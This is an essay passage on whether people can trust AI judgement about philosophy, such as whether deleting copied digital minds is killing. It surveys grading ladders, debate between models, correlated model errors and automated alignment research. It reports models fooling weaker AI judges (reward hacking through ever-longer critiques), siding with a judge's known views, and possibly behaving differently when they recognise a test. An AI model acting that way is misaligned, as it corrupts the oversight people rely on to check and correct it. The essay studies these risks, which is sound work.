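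Still, a parliament with a deadline needs a rule it can apply, and its members can agree on one without sharing a theory of consciousness. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect no consensus on which systems are conscious and argue that regulation should not depend on one. The five people could agree that companies must store copied minds for ten years instead of deleting them. The member who thinks deletion is killing could accept this because the minds would survive, and the data-centre owner because storage is cheap. Tessler and colleagues similarly say of their own results that people may endorse a statement as the outcome of a fair process while continuing to disagree, which they call a form of "settled disagreement".

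For that to work, the text has to be specific. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), Konya, Schirch and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn points of public consensus into draft policy clauses, which experts and the public then refined before a final vote. A group could also test a clause by asking each member separately how it applies to particular cases, such as a copy that asks to be deleted. If the five members gave different answers, they would know they had not yet agreed on a rule. An AI could write fifty such cases in a minute, but the members would still have to answer them.

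## The objection that AI philosophy must be trusted before it can be checked

Argument maps, forecasts and mediated discussions all leave the final judgement to people. A parliament with four years left may not have time to make it, and could ask an AI to judge, for example, whether deleting an exact copy of a digital mind is killing. The AI might answer in a minute, but people might need decades of debate to find out whether the answer was any good.

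According to the circularity objection, asking the AI does not get the parliament out of its difficulty. The argument runs as follows:

1. When events force choices about values quickly, people can keep pace only by relying on AI conclusions that they lack time to check.
2. Relying on those conclusions is reasonable only if people have good grounds for thinking that the AI is competent at philosophy.
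3. They could get such grounds from slow reflection, by working through the questions themselves and comparing answers, or from a settled metaphilosophy, which would tell them what a good method looks like.
4. They turned to AI because they had neither.
5. So relying on AI philosophy is unreasonable just when people most need it.

The argument is about grounds for trust because an AI might be competent without anyone knowing it. A minister who follows such an AI will get good advice, but only by luck, like a patient who picks an excellent surgeon at random. If the argument is sound, AI doesn't remove the time pressure, because the minister who once had to decide too quickly now has to trust the AI before there is time to check it.

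Most of the ideas behind the objection come from Wei Dai. The first topic listed for his June 2026 interview with Moorhouse for Forethought is whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI with crucial questions about the long-run future.

### Why people can't simply ask AI to solve metaphilosophy

A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* says that building AI to solve hard philosophical problems is like passing a hot potato from one hand to the other. Suppose someone can't explain conscious experience and decides to build a superintelligence that can. They have to keep it under control, so they try to specify human values, but that requires saying something about what conscious experience is, which is the problem they started with. If they guess, their guess will probably influence the AI's answer.

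Another commenter argued more generally that anyone with reason to believe a certain computation would solve a philosophical problem must already know a great deal about that problem, or about problems of its kind. Dai replied that it may be much easier to know about the kind of problem than about the particular one. For example, a programmer who gives an AI a good theory of decision-making can expect it to handle a complicated decision that the programmer barely understands. A solution to metaphilosophy could likewise give people grounds for trusting an AI that used it to solve philosophical problems.

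Metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so people can't hand it to an AI without already trusting the AI's philosophy. If humans have to solve it, *Wei Dai's Shortform* estimates that they may need at least several decades, based on comparable fields such as the philosophy of mathematics. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai reported that he had been interested in the problem for about ten years, wasn't making much progress alone, and knew of almost nobody else working on it.

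Developers can train AI to imitate philosophers without having a theory of philosophy. Dai explains the risk by comparing human philosophy to a theoretical computer that can always revise its earlier output, so nobody can tell whether an answer is final. Someone who trained a copy on this output could not see the computer's internal state, and would have no good way of knowing whether the copy would settle on the same answers.

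Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing arguments, evaluating them, and gradually changing how one does both in response to past arguments. In 2019 he thought machine learning might capture how people evaluate arguments, and models have since become fairly good at rating single objections. He expected the other two to be very hard to capture, because there are few examples to learn from and nobody can observe how a philosopher's sense of what matters changes. A model could therefore rate every known objection to deleting copied minds as well as experts do, but never produce the objection that people would have found decisive after 20 years.

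### The contrast with machine-checked proof

Mathematicians can check an AI's proof without first establishing that the AI is competent at that kind of mathematics. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, followed the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Readers only had to trust the checking program and make sure that the formal statement expressed the conjecture.

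A philosopher could also write an argument in Lean:

- Anything that can suffer has a right not to be deleted.
- This digital mind can suffer.
- Therefore this digital mind has a right not to be deleted.

Lean would confirm that the conclusion follows. But a data-centre owner could keep the first premise, add that this digital mind has no such right, and conclude that it can't suffer. Lean would confirm that argument too. The philosopher and the owner disagree about which premises are true, which Lean can't settle. A commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* mentions Edward Zalta's school of thought, which aims to formalise ontology, the study of what exists. Such work can expose hidden contradictions, but someone still has to defend the axioms in ordinary argument.

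Another commenter on the same post thinks philosophy's distinctive feature, if it has one, is how easily people get stuck in wrong answers, partly because contradictions are harder to notice than in mathematics. A commenter on Dai's 2019 essay gives the example that philosophers agreed for 2,300 years that knowledge is justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier thought of counterexamples. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right, for instance, has a true belief and a good reason for it, but doesn't know the time. If philosophers could miss that for so long, the people checking an AI's theory of digital minds could miss something similar for four years.

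### Competence that only appears to improve

Dai's comparison of AI philosophy to AI-drawn hands also applies to trust. Anyone can judge a drawn hand at a glance, so people's trust in image generators could keep up with the quality of the pictures. With philosophy, people's trust may not match the quality of the work. Dai worries that AI could seem to improve at philosophy when it hasn't, or seem to improve more than it has. Many people who would not rely on it today might then start to, and they could be hard to dissuade.

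AI might, for example, become reliable on familiar questions first. It might answer questions sensibly about promises, theft and medical consent, then wrongly apply the usual answer to a copied mind, much as three leading models counted ten fingers in the picture that showed eight. People would have learned to trust the AI on the familiar questions, and few of them could tell that this one was different.

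Dai also warns that AI could slow philosophy down. Models might improve faster at producing plausible arguments, and at persuading people that their own bad ideas are good, than at finding the truth. A parliament could then finish its debate on digital minds sooner and with more confidence, but further from a good answer.

### Keeping pace without relying on AI

People could avoid the circle by using AI only as a tool and making every decision themselves, however long it took, so that they never relied on conclusions they couldn't check. But this may not last, because as AI becomes more capable, refusing to defer to it becomes uncompetitive and infeasible for more and more decisions, as *How do we more safely defer to AIs*, a February 2026 essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues. A country that debated every rule on digital minds for a year might lose its AI companies to a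 neighbour whose AI wrote the rules in an afternoon.

Dai would rather slow events down with a long pause in AI development. He thinks more pauses could follow, because the first would build institutions and set a precedent. If people used the time to make AI better at philosophy, he thinks the next pause would also achieve more. One commenter on Dai's shortform replies that a pause long enough to help won't happen. Another doubts that even decades would be enough, since people have worked on some of the relevant problems for centuries.

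A pause of several decades would remove most of the pressure to trust AI early. Without a pause, people could still avoid relying on AI for some choices, especially those they can postpone with little harm. Avoiding that reliance would be harder where companies are already creating and deleting copies, because a parliament that postpones its decision allows the deletions to continue.

### The comparison with human judgement

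Nobody has independently verified that human philosophers are reliable either. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people know many things they can't directly verify, such as that the universe is billions of years old and didn't appear five minutes ago looking old. People also seem to have some philosophical knowledge, although evolution shaped them to reproduce, not to do philosophy. Developers, by contrast, could aim to make an AI philosophically competent. If a lack of independent proof ruled out relying on an AI, it would also rule out relying on Derek Parfit, a supreme court or one's own considered opinion.

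AI advice would also rarely replace the calm judgement of the best philosophers. Dai quotes an argument that the people making decisions fall far below that standard, and that today's Claude already has better philosophical reasoning and better starting values than the US president, Elon Musk or the general public. By this reasoning, a minister with twenty minutes to rule on a shutdown order should compare the AI's answer with what the minister could work out in that time.

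Dai responded that AI could give very different answers to different people, and he asked what Musk is hearing about philosophy from Grok, his own company's chatbot. Powerful people can choose their AI advisers, and some can decide how those advisers are trained. Dai shares the low opinion of human judgement and considers people terrible at both strategy and philosophy. But he takes the shortage of competent philosophers as a sign that civilisation isn't ready for advanced AI, so he would probably treat the comparison as another reason to slow down.

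Under this comparison, AI only has to be better than the judgement it would replace, not certain to be right. But AI mistakes can spread differently from human ones. Ministers in 50 countries will make different mistakes about digital minds, and some will notice that a neighbour's law works better. If all 50 consult the same model, they may make the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation. People have also had only a few years to learn how AI advisers go wrong, whereas they have long experience of how bribes, vanity or tiredness lead human judges astray and have designed courts with those failings in mind.

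### Recognising good philosophy

People may be able to tell good philosophy from bad without a theory of philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog argues that it is easier to see that Parfit's philosophy is very good than to do philosophy at that level. Philosophers took a very long time to think of Gettier's counterexamples, for example, but his paper is three pages long and a reader can follow the cases in minutes. If an AI found an equally clear counterexample to a draft law on copied minds, members of parliament could check it quickly.

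Refutations are easier to check than theories, however. A reader can see that a counterexample defeats a theory without being able to tell which theory is right. More than 60 years after Gettier's paper, philosophers still disagree about what knowledge is. Recognising a philosopher's skill doesn't show which theory is right either. Parfit's colleagues could admire his work and still reject his conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ideal follower of Kant might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian. A parliament that found the best philosophical AI in each tradition might have two excellent advisers who disagreed about deletion.

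Dai also does not think human evaluations are safe when AI optimises against them with superhuman power, as he wrote in a January 2026 comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. If developers reward a model whenever judges approve of its arguments, the model will learn whatever wins approval. That includes good reasoning, but it might also include a confident tone or mistakes too subtle for the judges to notice. People's judgements of philosophy would then become less reliable as developers trained harder on them.

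Judges can also test only for problems they have thought of. In 2019 a commenter suggested building many models of philosophy and gaining confidence if they kept agreeing as they improved. Dai replied that the models could all fail on whole classes of problems that nobody had yet discovered. For example, a panel might examine an AI thoroughly on the ethics of killing and never ask about a company that saves money by running a mind at a thousandth of its normal speed.

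### Carlsmith's case for taking the next few steps

Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), the essay Dai was commenting on, replies to the objection in more detail. It distinguishes between being good at the kind of philosophy people would endorse on reflection (capability) and being inclined to do that kind rather than another (disposition). Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, expects advanced AI to acquire the capability eventually by default. He thinks a superintelligence would know better than people do how they would extend their ethics to a new case, but he is more concerned about whether it would actually reason that way.

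He writes of "human-like" philosophy because some questions may have no objectively correct answer. For instance, there may be no single right way to extend existing moral practice to the use of pigs in medical experiments. People still care how AI extends it, and want it done in a way they would recognise as their own, even though they can't fully describe that way.

A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suspects that there is no correct metaphilosophy, just as there are no right preferences. This might seem to make the objection easier to answer, because if there is no right way to do philosophy, AI cannot get it wrong. But another commenter concludes that if there is no right answer for AI to discover, people have to work out which ways of reasoning they endorse before they delegate to agents smarter than themselves.

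Trust is also harder to earn when the worry is about an AI's disposition, because a test shows only what the AI can do while being tested. It might write a superb essay on how thoughtful people would come to regard deletion, then draft the law by other standards. Carlsmith also thinks ethics may be unusually hard to evaluate because it lacks feedback, as Dai had pointed out to Shah. Even if people see opinion settle on an answer, that answer may still be wrong.

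Even so, Carlsmith argues that people do not need to solve philosophy, or even know how they would solve it, before they build advanced AI. In his view, they need to take the next few steps well without knowing the full path, which has always been humanity's situation. People constantly make philosophical mistakes, about questions ranging from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a fetus is a person. Some of these mistakes do serious harm, but they threaten the whole future only if they make things permanently worse. Borderline cases can also matter less than clear ones. For example, someone who values life need not care much whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer program counts as alive.

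On this view, people could start with AI that follows instructions and doesn't try to escape their control. An AI needs little philosophical sophistication to recognise that it should not kill people or copy itself out of a laboratory. People could use this AI for work that doesn't depend on fine philosophical judgement, and later have it help with the questions that do.

The point about borderline cases doesn't carry over easily to digital minds. A copied mind is an unusual case of a person because it can branch and run from a backup, but if it can suffer, those features don't make its suffering matter less. The point about permanence applies better. A parliament that wrongly gives identical copies one shared vote can change the rule after the next election, but it can't bring back minds that companies erased while deletion was legal.

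Carlsmith also makes an exception for manipulation, where he thinks even minimal safety may require AI to extend human ideas well from the start. A superintelligence would be far better than an advertiser at predicting people's reactions, and people have only a rough idea of where fair persuasion ends. Often the AI could not simply ask them whether a case was fair. The situation might be too complicated to explain, there might be no time, or the AI might know that their answer would depend on how it described the case. People can't postpone this problem until better AI exists, because they would be relying on potentially manipulative AI to help build the better AI.

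This exception brings Carlsmith close to the circularity objection. People checking whether an AI has manipulated them have to use their own judgement, which the AI may have altered. Dai also singles out manipulation, and thinks defending against it may require solving metaphilosophy.

In his comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dai asked what would happen if AI became more competent than humans in most areas but its philosophy stayed worse or distorted. He thought it would probably be too late to stop by then. He later noticed one narrow way out, which is that a pause becomes possible if the AI realises that it is bad at philosophy and understands the implications. He expects AI to lack this strategic sense by default too, though that might be easier to fix than its philosophy. Dai would therefore probably agree that people need only take the next few steps well, but say that one of those steps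 is building AI they can no longer correct.

Dai also questioned whose philosophy AI should learn. People disagree so much that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers could impose their own tradition on everyone else without consent, try to reproduce the whole range of human traditions, or try to reproduce some compromise between them. He found none of these options acceptable. Carlsmith treats the choice as part of the wider question of whom AI should be aligned to, which he leaves open.

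### How far trust would lag behind need

The objection is weakest if it treats trust as all or nothing. Lange (2025) argues that people deciding whether to defer to AI should weigh its output alongside their other evidence, and not let it replace their own reasons. For example, a member of parliament who thinks there is a 50% chance that deletion is killing might move to 60% after reading an AI's argument, without fully accepting its conclusion. Redwood Research similarly hopes that the first AIs people defer to need not be perfectly wise, because they could make themselves wiser.

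How confident people need to be in a verdict before acting on it depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If following a wrong verdict would do as much harm as following a right one would do good, it makes sense to act once the verdict is more likely right than wrong. If a mistake would do 19 times as much harm, because it would let companies permanently erase millions of minds, people should wait until they are 95% confident.

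An invented example shows how long that could take. Suppose people think an AI is equally likely to be competent or merely persuasive. A panel of philosophers examines its work on a new set of questions for four months. A competent AI always passes, and a merely persuasive one passes with probability q. If the results of different examinations are independent, then after n passes in a row the probability that the AI is competent is

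P = 1 / (1 + qⁿ)

| Chance that a merely persuasive AI passes | Confidence after one pass | Passes needed for 95% | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 1 | 4 months |
| 50% | 66.7% | 5 | 1 year 8 months |
| 80% | 55.6% | 14 | 4 years 8 months |
| 95% | 51.3% | 58 | 19 years 4 months |

A proof checker belongs in the top row, and it works much faster than any panel. Philosophical examinations probably belong further down, and would move lower still as AI became more persuasive. Several panels could work at the same time, but philosophers with similar training tend to miss similar things, so five simultaneous passes would usually be weaker evidence than the formula implies. Developers also keep replacing their models, and a pass by one model is only partial evidence about the next.

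The strong form of the objection is that people can't reasonably rely on AI philosophy until they have done the slow work themselves. This fails because it would also forbid them to rely on human philosophers, and because it ignores choices they can reverse. For example, after a single pass in the 80% row, a parliament would have reason to follow the AI's advice to make companies store copied minds instead of deleting them, as long as storage was cheap and members could repeal the rule later.

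The objection still holds in a weaker form, which is that people will need to trust AI philosophy before they have enough grounds to. How fast they gain those grounds depends largely on how fast humans can examine the AI, while AI makes the choices arrive faster. The delay matters most for permanent choices about new kinds of case, where people need the most confidence and have the fewest past answers to compare. In 4 years, a parliament could fit in 12 examinations, one after another. If a merely persuasive AI would pass each of them 95% of the time, then after 12 passes the parliament would be only 65% confident in an AI that it needed to be 95% confident in.

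## Proposals for earning trust in AI philosophy step by step

Examinations by human panels are slow, and a persuasive AI might pass them without deserving to. Several people have therefore proposed ways to build up trust with less human time. AI systems could grade their successors, be tested on questions with known answers, reach the same conclusion independently, or argue against each other in front of a judge. None of these requires a finished theory of good philosophy, so if one of them worked well, the circularity objection would be much weaker.

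### Grading the next generation

Bentham's Bulldog describes an "escalating ladder" in which human philosophers first grade the reasoning of several versions of an AI system. Developers modify the system to earn higher grades until it is somewhat better at philosophy than most of its graders. That system then grades the next generation, which grades the one after it. After enough rounds, this would produce a system better at philosophy than any human. Graders are supposed to reward skill even when they disagree with the conclusion. For example, a philosopher who thinks identical copies should share one vote should still give a high grade to a system that argues well for giving each copy a vote.

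The step-by-step approach suits a society that must decide soon, because only the first step has to run at human speed. If a human panel took four months on that step and AI graders took a week on each of nine more, the whole process would take about six months.

But small errors add up. Suppose each grader has a 95% chance of picking the better of two reasoners, and nobody corrects a wrong choice. The chance that ten successive choices are all correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

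| Chance of a right choice at each step | All right after 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 77% | 27% | 7% | 0.5% |

The last row uses the rate at which experienced researchers agreed with the labels in TASTE, the test of choosing between research proposals. A wrong choice may do little harm if the two candidates were almost equally good. If later checks reversed half of the mistakes in the 95% row, the chance of ending up on track after ten steps would rise to about 78%.

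A bias that every grader shares would do more damage than occasional mistakes. Suppose the first panel slightly prefers arguments with comfortable conclusions. The first AI learns this preference and applies it when grading its successors, which then do the same. The tenth system could be very good at arguing for comfortable conclusions, such as that companies may keep deleting copied minds.

The ladder also requires graders to recognise reasoning better than their own. One reader who commented on the proposal at Forethought did not find it at all obvious that they can. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a related problem when they used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions to mark other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because they shared some of its mistakes, and underrated more accurate ones, because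 it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A judge that graded reasoning could do better, since a good argument might lead it to an answer it had missed. If it couldn't follow the argument, though, the ladder would stop near its graders' own level of reasoning.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a similar chain in AI safety research, in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next one is safe. Like Dai, they worry that AI trained to win approval will make mistakes its judges miss, and they add that some of these may be so unlike human mistakes that nobody thinks to look for them. Science often recovers from errors like these. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, but physicists gave the idea up after an experiment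 in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. A chain of AI philosophers that had gone wrong about deletion could not find its mistake by experiment.

When Moorhouse discussed these schemes with Bentham's Bulldog on Forethought's podcast, he was himself sceptical that repeated self-evaluation works as well as it would need to. People could re-examine every generation themselves, but they would understand less of what they were grading each time, and the process would lose most of its speed.

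### Practising on questions that have answers

The researcher Carl Shulman has suggested a plan that avoids grading philosophy at all, and Bentham's Bulldog considers it arguably the most promising one. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason by different rules. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general theories, even where they clash with intuition. The developers would then test them on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. The systems that did best would answer the questions nobody can check, such as whether deleting an exact copy is killing. People could also combine the views of several winners, so that one system's quirks would not decide the answer.

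Much of this could happen quickly. AI systems already forecast about as well as professionals over a few months, so a forecasting contest between them would be easy to run. The plan also replaces a panel's impressions with a record that anyone can inspect.

Testing an AI on checkable questions justifies trust in its philosophy only if the rules that succeed on those questions also succeed on ones that can't be checked. A system that gives little weight to strong intuitions would have an advantage in physics, where people's intuitions about heavy objects, light and time are often wrong. But it might also dismiss the widespread feeling that erasing a copy is killing. A perfect score in physics wouldn't show whether that feeling is a prejudice, like the belief that heavy things fall faster, or the best evidence anyone has.

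Two sets of rules could also do equally well on every checkable question and still give different answers about morality. Suppose one system counts a being's interests equally wherever it runs, and another gives less weight to beings that can be restored from a backup. Neither rule affects a proof or a weather forecast, so the tests could not distinguish the two systems. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that getting morality right may depend on starting with the right intuitions. He hopes that superintelligent systems would at least lack some common human biases, such as the failure to feel how much worse a million deaths are than a thousand.

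The evidence on whether good reasoning carries over is mixed. More capable models were better at rating philosophical objections, but they did not show better moral reasoning on *MoReBench*. Bowkis and colleagues also warn against taking encouragement from how well models write. Developers could train models to write well using human feedback because people can tell good writing from bad. That success is weak evidence of how models will do on tasks where human feedback is itself unreliable.

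More fundamentally, they argue that people can't directly measure whether a skill has carried over to a task whose results they can't evaluate. Developers would need either a theory that reliably predicted how training generalises or a better way to evaluate the hard task. A partial test would use problems that people solved after a model's training data ends. Science produces many of these each year, but philosophy produces only a few, such as new counterexamples and impossibility proofs, and they come from the part of philosophy that is already easiest to check.

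One of Forethought's readers argued that people can judge a system by whether its basic rules of reasoning seem plausible in their own right, as well as by its test results. Bentham's Bulldog suggested adding philosophical questions to the tests where people are already confident of the answer. The reader thought this an improvement, but pointed out that someone would still need a method for deciding which answers to label as right. There may be very few such answers about digital minds. Most people are confident that torturing a mind that can suffer is wrong, but a system could get that right under almost any rules.

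### Agreement among independent systems

Bentham's Bulldog recommends using several methods and trusting the results where they agree. If systems with different training and different rules all concluded that deletion is killing, that would be some evidence that they were right. The evidence would be stronger if the systems were likely to make different mistakes.

Suppose eleven judges each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If all eleven agree, and the two answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds are about 86 to 1 that they are right. But if the judges always err together, their unanimous verdict is right only 60% of the time, the same as one judge's.

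Real judges will fall somewhere in between. If they all follow the same influence on half of the questions and judge independently on the rest, the majority of eleven will be right about 68% of the time. With 101 judges that rises to 79%, and adding more judges could never raise it above 80%.

AI systems often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues studied 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In another set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for a plan that relies on agreement between the best models.

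Shared errors can be hard to tell from shared insight. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, a 2024 paper, looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models had apparently got wrong. On one question every model chose the same "wrong" answer, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. Some of this agreement arose because the test was flawed. People could correct the test, but there is no answer sheet for whether deleting a digital mind is killing. If eleven models all answered that it isn't, the reason might be a good argument, or it might be that they were all trained on the same few thousand pages by companies that sell digital minds.

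Adding more AI judges may not help either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of three or seven AI judges decide disputed claims about science and technology. They instructed some judges to start from a true belief and others from a false one, with one side outnumbering the other by a single judge. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of one model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

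The composition of the panel mattered more than its size. On panels of seven copies of one model, judges abandoned a correct minority view during discussion 16.5% of the time, but switched from an incorrect one to the correct one only 8.6% of the time. On panels that mixed models from different companies and gave them different personas, judges abandoned correct minority views 11.1% of the time and corrected mistaken ones 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. A parliament that consulted several AI systems would therefore do well to choose different ones and collect their verdicts before they discuss the question.

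The September 2026 paper *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases where at least one is wrong. Measures like this could help people choose systems that fail differently. But they only work on questions with known answers, and two models that make different mistakes in chemistry could still share a moral blind spot.

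The same problem affects agreement between pieces of research. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers that each suggest a new system is safe. If all ten rely on the same mistaken picture of how AI systems work, together they may be little better evidence than one. Ten AI essays on deletion could also rest on one doubtful theory of personal identity, even if no two used the same argument.

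### Debate before a weaker judge

In a debate, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. People can take the verdict as advice, or developers can use it as a reward for training the debaters. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2018, hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one. If they are right, a parliament could judge an argument about digital minds that it could not have written, because the opposing model would point out the argument's weakest step.

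Debate did well in early tests. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help and 78% with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. AI judges were right more often when the debaters were more persuasive, but were misled more often when a single adviser was more persuasive.

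In those experiments, the debaters could quote a text the judge had never seen, an advantage they would lack in most moral disputes. A parliament can read the same facts about digital minds as its AI systems, but may reason about them less well. To test debate without this advantage, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic where nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate still beat a single adviser on all nine tasks in the study. But where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, the judge did about as well, or nearly as well, answering alone.

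The 2025 paper *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate on disputed claims about COVID-19 and the climate. AI judges' accuracy improved more with a single adviser than with debate when the adviser was right, but it fell a lot when the adviser was wrong. Their accuracy was more stable with debate.

Carro and colleagues tested debate in several experiments with 507 people, using unfamiliar topics such as mirror life. About half the participants started with a false belief about their topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Each question had two possible answers, so 57.6% is only modestly better than chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement.

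| Experiment | Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | 48% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |

The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but debate did not clearly help most of the AI judges. This weakens the case for using debates on the ladder, where AI systems do nearly all the judging.

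*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers an explanation for such mixed results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming and logic problems, a second criticise the solution, and a weaker third judge it. The critic helped in three of the five combinations of models tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. A judge can check a claim that a program fails on a certain input by working through that input, but it has no comparable way to check a claim that an argument about deletion overlooks the value of a continuing life.

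Debate may be more useful for training AI than for advising people. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its rewards rose while its answers got worse. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers instead of using the judge's verdicts. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the lowest and highest figures.

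In early runs, the critic also learned to cheat by writing longer and longer critiques, which swayed the judge, and it soon won almost every debate. The researchers fixed this with a 150-word limit, which also left the critic less room to explain its arguments. They could tell that the fix worked because they had the correct answers. Developers would have no such answers for debates about deletion, so if a critic won every one, they would not know whether it had the better arguments or had found another weakness in the judge.

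All these experiments used questions with known answers. In an earlier paper, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) held debates on 145 moral and other subjective questions, so they could not calculate how often the judge was right. They first recorded what each model believed, then asked which side it wanted to argue before a judge described as holding the opposite view. The models often chose the judge's side. If a parliament let its AI debaters choose their positions, they might all argue for what it already believed.

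The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which supports Irving's hope if belief is a fair guide to truth. But when they argued against their beliefs, another model rated their arguments as clearer and more relevant. About 85% of the time, the judge also picked the same side of a question whichever models were debating. The researchers suspected that the judge's prior beliefs largely determined the verdict. Because the judge was also an AI, the experiment doesn't show how people would respond.

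Debate might still help people with moral questions by breaking those questions into smaller ones. A parliament could then rule on one disputed step, such as whether a backup made yesterday preserves everything that matters about a person. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of these smaller questions will still require judgements on which experts disagree. Breaking up a moral question helps only if people can judge the parts better than the whole, and nobody has shown that they can.

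### Expert examples and inspecting the reasoning

The first method Carlsmith lists in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* is for developers to collect the best human philosophical reasoning and train AI on it. Debate and similar techniques come later in the list. Carlsmith especially wants examples from practice, in which someone has to extend a principle to a new case, because most academic papers argue about general theories. AI might therefore learn more from a hospital ethics committee's discussion of whether to restore a patient's deleted AI companion than from another paper on personal identity. He would also train related skills, such as good forecasters' calibration and good novelists' sensitivity to language.

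Experts would then evaluate the AI's work, including reasoning they could not have produced themselves. This uses experts' time better than asking them to write everything, but their time still limits how fast the work can go. No experts have long experience with copied minds, so examples will be scarcest on the questions where the AI most needs them.

Carlsmith also proposes studying how trained dispositions generalise. Developers could train a model on examples about animals and medical consent, let it reflect on its principles, and see what it concluded about digital minds. He would also let models modify themselves, in a safely contained setting, to see where their reflection leads. Repeating the process with slightly different examples would show how fragile the conclusions are. If changing a hundred examples out of ten thousand led a model to permit deleting digital minds when it had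 previously opposed it, nobody should rely on its conclusion. A stable conclusion would be more reassuring, but it could still be wrong, and a model that recognised the experiment might behave differently outside it.

Inspecting the reasoning process could help with that last problem. Suppose a model's answer is that deleting a copy is wrong because it ends a life the copy wanted to continue. Researchers could look inside the model for signs that this reason influenced the answer, or that the answer was simply fitted to what the questioner seemed to want to hear. They wouldn't need to know whether deletion is wrong. Inspection is therefore especially relevant to an AI's disposition, which its essays alone can't establish.

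It would be easier to rule out bad processes this way than to certify good ones. Flattery is plainly a bad reason for a moral conclusion. But philosophers disagree about how much weight intuitions should have, so seeing how much weight a model gave them would not settle whether that weight was right. Even so, ruling out flattery and deceit would remove some of the most worrying ways an AI could pass a panel's examination.

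Finally, Carlsmith wants AI to help with all of this. He expects that automating the more empirical safety research would lead to better ways of evaluating research on questions that experiments can't settle. AI has since made a good start on the empirical research.

### Where researchers can measure success

Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) that AI agents had reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, devised training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared the results. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

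The researchers also asked 28 experienced people for ideas and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents found a better method on all seven problems these people addressed, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from about 150 attempts while the humans could not revise their ideas. It still shows how fast AI can work when it gets a score after every attempt.

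In one experiment that resembled a step on the ladder, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after full safety training. A weaker AI can therefore improve a stronger one, at least when it has a good test to aim at.

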